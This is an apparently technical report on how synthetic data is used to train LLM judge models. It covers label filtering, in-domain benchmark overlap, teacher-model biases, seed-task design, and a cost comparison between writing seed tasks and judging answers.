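If the two matrices are equal, this becomes wθ_point + (1 − w)θ_pair, the weighted average that merging produces. If they differ, joint training can move some parameters a lot and leave others unchanged. CPA's pairs come from the same items as its pointwise data, so the two kinds of training mostly move the parameters in the same direction. Pairs from an unrelated dataset may move the judge away from its pointwise task, and merging can then do better. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the pairs' source.

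### When an answer written to deserve a 3 doesn't

Models often fail to write answers of the intended quality. When GPT-4 later graded the answers in Feedback Bench, its grades only loosely matched its original targets, partly because its grading is inconsistent but probably also because some answers weren't of the intended quality.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues show a training example in which the altered instruction clearly failed to produce a worse answer. The user asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers say 35% and show the same working, but one calls it a "percentage difference" and the other a "percentage increase". In the training data, the first answer is judged better on the grounds that its wording is more specific. Training on this example gives a judge practice in inventing a reason to prefer one of two equally good answers.

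Their filter couldn't be expected to catch such cases. If two answers are equally good and the judge picks each half the time, the chance that at least one of 15 independent judgments matches the label is

1 − 0.5¹⁵ ≈ 0.99997

Even if the label is wrong and the judge agrees with it only one time in ten, the filter keeps the pair 79% of the time. The filter is therefore a good way to find an explanation that supports the label, but a poor test of whether the label is correct. Requiring most of the 15 judgments to agree with the label would be stricter, but it would also remove difficult pairs that are most useful for training the judge.

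A separate model makes a better check. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to confirm that the intended labels fit the altered answers before using those answers to test judges. People can also accept, edit or reject each item. CPA's checker is also a different model from the judge being trained, but its writer and checker are both DeepSeek models and may miss some of the same errors.

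In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a judge model voted 32 times on each of more than 200,000 synthetic pairs. On average, 91.9% of the votes matched the majority for helpfulness and 88.1% for summarization. The paper warns that this stability doesn't show agreement with human preferences, since a model can make the same mistake every time. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 50 comparisons per task to check the separate judge that evaluated their trained models.

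### When the errors are too obvious

A planted error can also be so easy to find that a judge learns little from it. If a model copies a good answer and changes one fact, the judge can compare the two texts and look only at what changed. Real answers usually differ in many ways, and the judge has to decide which differences matter.

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed their test of multi-turn judging to prevent this. They generate two separate conversations about the same document and plant one flaw in one of them, such as a later turn that contradicts an earlier one. The assistant in the better conversation must face the same difficulty. For example, if the flaw is a made-up answer to a question the document doesn't cover, the user in the better conversation also asks such a question, and the assistant admits that it doesn't know. The flawed turn must match the others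 in tone and length.

A verifier then compares the plan for each conversation with the intended flaw, checks that this flaw appears only in the chosen turn, and looks for support in the document for every other factual claim. The verifier is given the intended flaw, so its task is easier than the judge's. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation and identifies both the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Tang and colleagues used this method to build a benchmark, but it could also produce training data, including the multi-turn examples that JudgeLM lacks.

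Their results also show why developers shouldn't simply keep the pairs that are hardest for judges. Judges sometimes fail on a pair because its label is wrong, and both a human audit and a fine-tuning experiment showed that wrong labels were concentrated among the hardest pairs.

The two answers in a CPA pair are supposed to differ only in whether they meet the criterion, but those in the published example differ in other ways too. The prompt asks how to pickpocket a stranger. The original answer says to stay within 10 feet and out of sight, which reads more like advice for a video game, while the new answer is a formal refusal that offers help with personal safety instead. A judge could tell them apart by the words "I cannot" and would learn little about borderline requests. Zangooei and colleagues suggest a finer method for scored data, in which each new answer moves up or down by one level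 of the rubric. That would give a judge practice at telling a 3 from a 4, but small differences are the hardest for a checker to confirm.

### When the test comes from the same process as the training data

Kim and colleagues made Preference Bench by pairing Feedback Bench's answers, so, like Feedback Bench, it comes from the same process as Prometheus's training data. The larger Prometheus 2 judge beat GPT-4 on these two tests but not on tests that other people built.

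| Test | Made like the training data? | Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench (correlation with target scores) | Yes | 0.898 | 0.753 |
| FLASK (correlation with human scores) | No | 0.555 | 0.679 |
| Preference Bench (accuracy) | Yes | 90.7% | 85.5% |
| HHH Alignment (accuracy) | No | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| MT-Bench human votes, without ties (accuracy) | No | 72.0% | 79.9% |
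| Auto-J's test, without ties (accuracy) | No | 80.0% | 83.1% |

The 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 beat the larger model on Preference Bench, with 93.3%, but did worse on the other three pairwise tests. Preference Bench seems to measure how well a judge has learned the patterns in this dataset. Kim and colleagues label it an in-domain test, but a reader who looks only at the highest scores could miss that.

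CPA's test has a less visible overlap with its training data. For factual correctness, it uses TruthfulQA questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Zangooei and colleagues split the data by answer, so the same question can appear in training with its right answer and in the test with its wrong one. CPA then adds a new wrong answer to the training data, and this answer may resemble the one in the test. This could explain some of the rise from 94.5 to 97.7 on that criterion. The overlap also makes the comparison with general models less meaningful. The trained judge averaged 90.4 over the six criteria, compared with 78.6 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but Gemini had no examples of how each dataset assigns its labels.

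Splitting by question would fix that overlap. Synthetic instructions are also less of a problem in a test if people supply the verdicts. For *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model*, Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025) paid for human scores on two tests of their judge, Themis, one with synthetic instructions and one with instructions from real users. On a measure that gives full credit for the exact score and a quarter for being one point off, Themis nearly matched GPT-4 on the synthetic instructions (0.582 against 0.590). It was further behind on the real ones (0.559 against 0.595), so the synthetic test alone would have slightly overstated how close Themis is to GPT-4.

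### When the judge picks up the teacher's habits

GPT-4 wrote nearly everything in the Feedback Collection. Its bad answers probably differ from a weak model's, because a strong model can write a fluent, well-organised answer with a deliberate fault. The prompt for the reference answers specified that they should look like good GPT-4 responses. A judge trained on this data could learn to associate high scores with GPT-4's style, and may then underrate good answers in other styles. Kim and colleagues checked for a preference for longer answers and found none, but they did not test for a preference for GPT-4's style.

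Teacher models also tend to favour particular scores. DeepSeek-R1 tended to give POLLUX's training answers the middle score. In an early version of Themis's data, 56% of the scores were 4, and the resulting judge gave far too many 4s. Hu and colleagues removed some of the records scored 4, which reduced the judge's average error from 1.07 points to 0.91.

Training on equal numbers of every score may also make a judge too critical. People preferred Prometheus's explanations to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time, but when they rejected one of Prometheus's, it was mainly for being too critical. Kim and colleagues attribute this to specialised training. Another possible cause is that two fifths of the answers in its training data deserved a 1 or a 2, probably a far larger share than a judge would see when grading a good model.

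Using several models to write the answers makes the answers more varied in style. Hu and colleagues used five, ranging from a 6-billion-parameter model to GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 did all the grading, so the judge could learn GPT-4's preferences.

### Why more synthetic judgments may not make a better judge

Hu and colleagues tried to control the mix of tasks from the start. They used GPT-4 to help define ten scenarios, including translation, role-playing and programming, and 81 evaluation criteria. For seven scenarios, a model wrote questions based on Wikipedia passages. That worked badly for maths, programming and reading comprehension, so for those they told a model to act as a test writer and specified details such as the subject, audience and difficulty. This produced 21,974 instructions, from which they built 14,010 training records.

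They then tested whether more of this data made a better judge, using an overall score on which random guessing gets 0. When they added records at random, performance peaked at 800 records. With a well-chosen mix of scenarios, 800 records scored 0.396, close to the full dataset's 0.401.

Selecting records by difficulty worked better. If Q is the judging prompt, A is GPT-4's judgment and L is the model's average error in predicting A, their measure is

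difficulty = L(A | Q) / L(A)

A high difficulty value means that reading the prompt barely helps the model predict the judgment. The cause can be a hard case or a bad judgment from GPT-4, so the most extreme records were removed before selection by difficulty. The best judge was trained on 3,200 records and scored 0.410.

The differences between these judges are small, and Hu and colleagues chose the best settings using the same tests they report results on. The effects of the scenario mix were much larger and harder to explain. One change in the proportions, still with 800 records, cut the score from about 0.4 to 0.2. A judge trained only on translation or only on programming did worse on that scenario than judges trained on some of the other sets, or even worse than before training. Hu and colleagues attribute this to flaws in GPT-4's judgments, but with so few records, some of it could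 be chance.

JudgeLM's agreement with GPT-4, by contrast, kept rising as the training set grew to 100,000 examples. The two results are compatible because Zhu and colleagues measured how well their judge matched its teacher, while Hu and colleagues measured how well theirs matched people. Training on more of a teacher's judgments can make a judge agree with the teacher more, even where the teacher is wrong.

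## When is it worth writing new seed tasks, and how should it be done?

The case for new seed tasks rests on three claims. First, public instruction collections lack tasks that judges will meet in use. Second, when a model expands a set of seeds, the new tasks stay close to the seeds, so expansion doesn't add the missing kinds of task. Third, writing a few hundred tasks takes little work compared with judging many thousands of answers.

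There is good evidence that tasks are missing, although nobody has measured how many. The claim about expansion also holds for ordinary self-instruct. But a developer can get examples of a missing type of task by naming it in the prompt, without any seeds, so people don't necessarily have to write new seeds.

Whether writing instructions costs less than judging the answers depends on who does the judging. In the Russian POLLUX project, which *Eye of Judgement* describes, experts took about two hours to write each of 2,100 instructions, at $10.73 an hour, for a total of about $45,000. Experts then graded 11,500 answers to those instructions, which cost $262,316. But most developers have a model do the judging, and then writing costs more than judging.

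The case for new seed tasks also assumes that filling a gap in the training data improves the judge. Experiments that add one kind of data at a time suggest that it often does, but they used existing data, and a strong base model may already judge an unfamiliar task well. New seed tasks therefore make the most sense when a judge is known to fail on an important task and no existing source has good examples of it.

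### Pooling old judgments

The cheapest source of training data is human judgments that earlier studies have already published. FLAMe, a 2024 family of judges from Google researchers, was trained on more than 5 million of these judgments, covering about 100 evaluation tasks. According to Xu and colleagues, judges trained on large pools like this handled new tasks and criteria and were less prone to common biases. This suggests that not every kind of task needs its own examples.

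Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) pooled about 2 million candidate examples for *CompassJudger-1* and trained on roughly 900,000. More than a third of the pool came from PandaLM, JudgeLM and UltraFeedback. Some of the old verdicts came from models like ChatGPT, so the team had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judge those tasks again. They also sorted the questions into categories, dropped examples from the large categories and repeated examples from the small ones. Repeating examples makes the categories more balanced but adds no new tasks, so it can't fill an empty category.

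The gains were uneven. The 7-billion-parameter CompassJudger matched GPT-4o's verdicts 68.7% of the time, compared with 59.0% for a general model of the same size. Its agreement with people's votes rose from 53.5% to 58.3% on Chinese conversations, but only from 56.7% to 57.0% on English ones. Much of the pooled data consisted of preferences with no explanation. When their share of the training data rose from 66% to 83%, the score on Cao and colleagues' own benchmark, which also tests critiques in set formats, fell from 0.697 to 0.438. The score on RewardBench, which only requires a choice between two answers, barely changed.

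None of the named public datasets in the pool is specifically about tool use. When Xu and colleagues later tested the 32-billion-parameter CompassJudger on When2Call, it scored 51.9%, while a 20-billion-parameter general model with no judge training scored 61.3%. The two have different base models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but we would expect this result if the pool has the same gaps as the old datasets in it.

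### Adding harder questions

Developers can address those gaps without writing any tasks, as Xu and colleagues did for their own judges, called FARE. They added about 1.1 million synthetic examples to their 1.4 million existing ones. They took the questions from harder sets that other researchers had already published, so the new material was mainly the answers and labels. Some of these sets were older, such as the competition problems in MATH, from 2021, and the logic questions in ReClor, from 2020.

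The results are strong, especially where answers can be checked. On a test of finding the first wrong step in a maths solution, the 20-billion-parameter judge scored 84.4, up from 73.9 for its base model and close to GPT-5's 84.6. In another test, a small model wrote ten answers to each maths problem and the same judge picked one. This raised accuracy from 24.7% to 50.8%, while a perfect judge would have reached 53.5%. The judges also became less sensitive to the order of the answers with more training data.

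It's hard to say how much the harder questions contributed, because Xu and colleagues didn't train a judge without them. Their ablations tested the training recipe. Ordering the examples from easy to hard raised the smaller judge's score on finding wrong steps from 53.4 to 58.0 but had almost no effect on pairwise judging. Changing the share of examples with no explanation from 30% to 70% moved the average by less than 3 points.

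A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to improving a judge in one weak area. Training on the 2.5 million general examples had put the 20-billion-parameter judge 11.7 points ahead of its base model at judging the quality of software tests. One further round of training on 15,000 pairs of code answers, less than 1% of the size of the original data, added another 10.5 points. The pairs came from an existing dataset, so the experiment supports targeting a weak area but doesn't show that people need to write the tasks.

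### Mining what users ask

Logs of real conversations can contain tasks that no developer would have thought of. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 155,577 preferences from users of Chatbot Arena. They learned a weight for each preference, so that the most useful ones would count for more. To learn the weights, they trained a model, measured its error on a target set of good examples, and calculated how a small change to each weight would have affected that error. They then adjusted the weights and repeated these steps.

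With a target set of maths, science and coding, this weighting reduced the loss (a measure of prediction error) on unseen examples by 15% compared with equal weights. Its loss of 0.578 also beat the 0.619 reached by the best method that keeps some examples and discards the rest. Weighting is a good alternative to new seeds if the log has relevant examples that are rare or buried in noise, but it can't help if the log has none. The target set here also had 6,796 examples, and a developer who already has thousands of good examples of a task may not need new seeds for it.

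Cleaning logs can also remove the tasks developers are looking for. The POLLUX team started with 270,000 Russian prompts from WildChat, removed duplicates and prompts longer than 200 words, and grouped the rest into 4,500 clusters. Three researchers then gave the task in each cluster a short name. The team dropped every name that occurred only once, which eliminated 43.5% of the clusters, and merged the others into 35 task types. This is a reasonable way to find out what people commonly ask, but for someone looking for gaps, the long prompts and one-off tasks are probably the most interesting part of the log and worth reading before they are discarded.

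### Writing tasks from a taxonomy

For POLLUX, ten panels of experts, including editors, translators and programmers, then divided the 35 types into 152 more specific tasks, such as writing in the style of a particular author. The experts wrote the 2,100 instructions from scratch, without the internet or reference books. Two of the researchers checked whether each instruction fitted its task and difficulty level, and sent 16% back for revision.

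These instructions became the test set. Having experts write training data on the same scale would have roughly doubled the project's cost, and using the same experts might have leaked the test into the training data. So three models wrote 78,000 training instructions from the descriptions of the tasks and difficulty levels, and 26,000 remained after filtering. Experts had refined the taxonomy behind the training data, but they wrote none of the training tasks.

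The best argument for written seeds is how much the experts' instructions differed from the models'. The experts' summarizing tasks averaged 3,297 characters, including the text to summarize, while the models' averaged 955. For questions about a text, the averages were 3,253 and 598. For literary writing, the experts' requests were shorter, averaging 75 characters to the models' 906. *Eye of Judgement* describes the models' instructions as more like exam questions and the experts' as closer to what users write. So a model given only a task's name and description can produce instructions that fit the category but look little like real requests. A few written examples might fix this, but the POLLUX team didn't test it.

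### How did the POLLUX judges do on task types they had never seen?

The team kept eight of the 35 task types out of the judges' training: playing a character (in formal and informal settings), applied brainstorming, recommendations, literary writing, changing code, style transfer, and answering questions about a text. The table compares two of the judges with GPT-4o and with their teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. Error is the average distance from the experts' score, mostly on a scale from 0 to 2.

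| Judge | Correlation with experts, withheld types | Error, withheld types | Error, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLLUX 7B | 0.619 | 0.489 | 0.456 |
| POLLUX 32B | 0.627 | 0.483 | 0.444 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.647 | 0.356 | 0.273 |
| GPT-4o | 0.674 | 0.335 | 0.259 |

On task types withheld from its training, the 32B POLLUX judge's correlation was within 0.02 of its teacher's and 0.05 of GPT-4o's. Its errors were larger on these types than on the test as a whole, but the increase was even larger for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The withheld types therefore seem to be harder for every judge, and the POLLUX judges show no extra loss of accuracy from not having trained on them. This is evidence against the need for new seeds.

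This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the withheld types were similar to types in the training data. The judges were trained on plenty of journalistic, official and scientific writing, for example, but no literary writing. Character play was the only broad group missing entirely from the training data. The 32B judge's errors on character play were 0.525 and 0.477, towards the high end of its range for types it was trained on.

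The team also withheld six criteria, mostly literary ones, and on several of these the trained judges had smaller errors than their teacher. On dramatic structure, the 32B judge's error was 0.44 and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.73. This may be mainly because the POLLUX judges give low scores, which are close to the experts' scores whenever the experts are strict. Their average score on the withheld types was about 1.2, compared with 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1. On the metre of verse, the 7B and 32B judges had errors of 1.06 and 1.14, both larger than if they had always answered 1.

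Scores from M-Prometheus, a 14-billion-parameter multilingual judge, had a correlation of only 0.02 with the experts' scores. Its average score was 3.5 on a scale with a maximum of 2, so it was apparently still using the five-point scale from its training, a problem that new seed tasks would not have solved.

### What does a fixed budget buy?

*Human or Synthetic?* (November 2026) compares human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. It estimates that a human-labelled pair costs about $1.30 and a synthetic pair for the helpfulness task about 1 cent, so $1,000 would buy 769 human pairs or nearly 100,000 synthetic ones.

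The researchers trained three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on synthetic data and on human data. With synthetic data, the models made most of their progress within the first few hundred dollars of spending. One model's win rate on helpfulness then fell from 0.876 to 0.794 at the $1,000 level. Human data overtook synthetic data on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. It never caught up on summarization. Human preferences inferred from Reddit scores left all three models worse than they were before training.

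Some of this should carry over to judges. The prices are relevant because judge training records have the same parts, and the early levelling-off probably carries over too. One small model had generated all the synthetic conversations and one judge had labelled them, and the researchers suspect that each additional example added less new information. If so, a developer with money left over should buy different kinds of task before more of the same kind.

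The ranking of the two sources is a less reliable guide. A chat model can learn from two decent answers even if the label between them is slightly arbitrary, but a judge learns to reproduce the label. The study also tested the models on the same two kinds of task they had trained on, so it can't show how much adding a missing kind of task would help. Finally, it compares all-human data with all-synthetic data, while in a seeded dataset people write a few hundred tasks and models do everything else. The researchers leave small amounts of targeted human data to future work.

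When they divided $13,000 between human and synthetic data, the resulting models nearly always did worse than models trained on the better source alone. Driss and colleagues, however, found that a mixture beat human data alone once they had learned a weight for each example. Simply combining old and new data may therefore hide the benefit of the new tasks.

### How to build the dataset

Suppose a housing charity wants a judge to check a chatbot's replies to tenants. The table shows how many training examples exist for each combination of task and criterion. The figures are invented.

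| Task type | Accurate? | Plain language? | States every deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a tenant's question | 900 | 40 | 0 |
| Summarize a lease | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Draft a letter to a landlord | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Explain an eviction notice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

1. List the intended uses. The best source is a few hundred real requests, read by someone who knows the work. If the service is new, the charity's advisers can describe the requests they get and the mistakes that do the most harm.

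2. Draw a grid of task types by criteria. Criteria that overlap should be merged. Five POLLUX researchers compared 22 candidate criteria two at a time and reduced them to 13. Some cells will make no sense, such as whether a piece of computer code rhymes, and the developer can cross these out. POLLUX has 66 criteria, but only about 16 apply to a typical answer.

3. Find the empty cells that matter. This means labelling the existing data by both task type and criterion, using the same labellers throughout. An empty cell isn't always a problem, so it's worth giving the current judge a dozen hand-made cases for each one. If the judge already handles eviction notices well, the charity can spend its money elsewhere.

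4. Write the seeds. Each one should read like a real request and include whatever material comes with it, such as the full lease. A seed for a judge should also say what separates a good answer from a tempting bad one. For the lease, a bad summary might be clear and accurate but omit the date by which the tenant must give notice. The developer should include easy and hard cases, and have a second person check that each seed belongs in its cell.

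5. Expand each cell separately, so that common tasks don't crowd out rare ones. POLLUX kept only a third of its generated instructions, so the model may have to write three times as many as the dataset needs. Several models should then answer the instructions, including weak ones that make realistic mistakes. It also helps to judge the same answers against more than one criterion, so that the trained judge can't ignore the criteria.

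6. Check a random sample by hand, looking at the verdicts as well as the instructions. If 20 of 200 records are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 15%. Two people should label the sample independently. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers agreed on 80% of comparisons for helpfulness but only 60% for summarization. When people disagree that often, the criterion probably needs rewriting, and more data won't help.

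7. Withhold whole task types for testing. The choice has to come before expansion, and it should include close relatives. If the charity withholds eviction notices but trains on rent-increase notices, it will learn little about unfamiliar tasks. The test should use tasks that people wrote, preferably people who didn't write the training seeds. For comparison, the developer also needs results from the untrained model and from a judge trained on an equal amount of old data, so that a larger dataset can't explain the improvement.

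### What would it cost?

A larger grid might have 20 task types and 10 criteria, with every cell needing to be filled. At 3 seeds per cell, people have to write 600 seeds. Expanding each seed into 50 instructions gives 30,000 instructions, and each needs at least one judgment.

| Work | Basis for the price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 600 seeds | POLLUX: 2 hours each at $10.73 an hour | $12,900 |
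| 30,000 judgments by GPT-4 in 2023 | JudgeLM: about $4,000 for 100,000 | $1,200 |
| 30,000 judgments by an open 32-billion-parameter model | *Human or Synthetic?*: July 2026 prices | $9 to $18 |
| The same, with 32 votes on each | As above | $300 to $570 |
| 30,000 judgments by experts, on one criterion each | POLLUX: 3.1 minutes each at $10.73 an hour | $16,600 |
| 30,000 human preferences | *Human or Synthetic?*: $1.30 each | $39,000 |

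The 2023 figure may be too high, because Zhu and colleagues collected two judgments for each question. If their $4,000 covered both, 30,000 judgments would have cost about $600. A frontier model costs more than an open one. At Subramanian's prices for choosing the best of sixteen answers, 30,000 judgments would cost $2,400 with GPT-5.6 and $3,900 with Claude Opus 5.5. These are rough upper limits, since comparing only two answers should cost less. Generating the answers adds only a few dollars if small open models write them.

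Writing the seeds therefore costs about ten times as much as the judging did in 2023, and around a thousand times as much as a single judging pass with an open model does now. Seeds are cheaper than judging only if people do the judging, and even then they cost only slightly less than having experts check one criterion per answer. At $50 an hour, which is more realistic for specialists in many countries, the 600 seeds would cost $60,000.

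Cheap judging strengthens another argument for new seeds. When verdicts cost almost nothing, a developer can judge as many answers as they like, so the choice of instructions becomes the main limit on what the dataset covers. Cheap judging also lets the developer spend less on writing. If each seed serves three criteria, 200 seeds can fill the grid for about $4,300. Expanding them gives 10,000 instructions, and judging each against three criteria still produces 30,000 judgments.

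Testing adds to the cost. Withholding 4 of the 20 task types from the original plan leaves 480 seeds and 24,000 instructions for training. The other 120 seeds can be used for testing, but that is only 30 per type. Raju and colleagues needed about 100 per type for steady results, and reaching that number would require writing another 280 tasks for about $6,000.

A developer can start with a small part of this. Thirty seeds for the ten cells where the current judge does worst would cost about $640 and expand to 1,500 instructions. If training on those instructions doesn't improve the judge on new, human-written tasks from the same ten cells, writing the other 570 seeds would be hard to justify.
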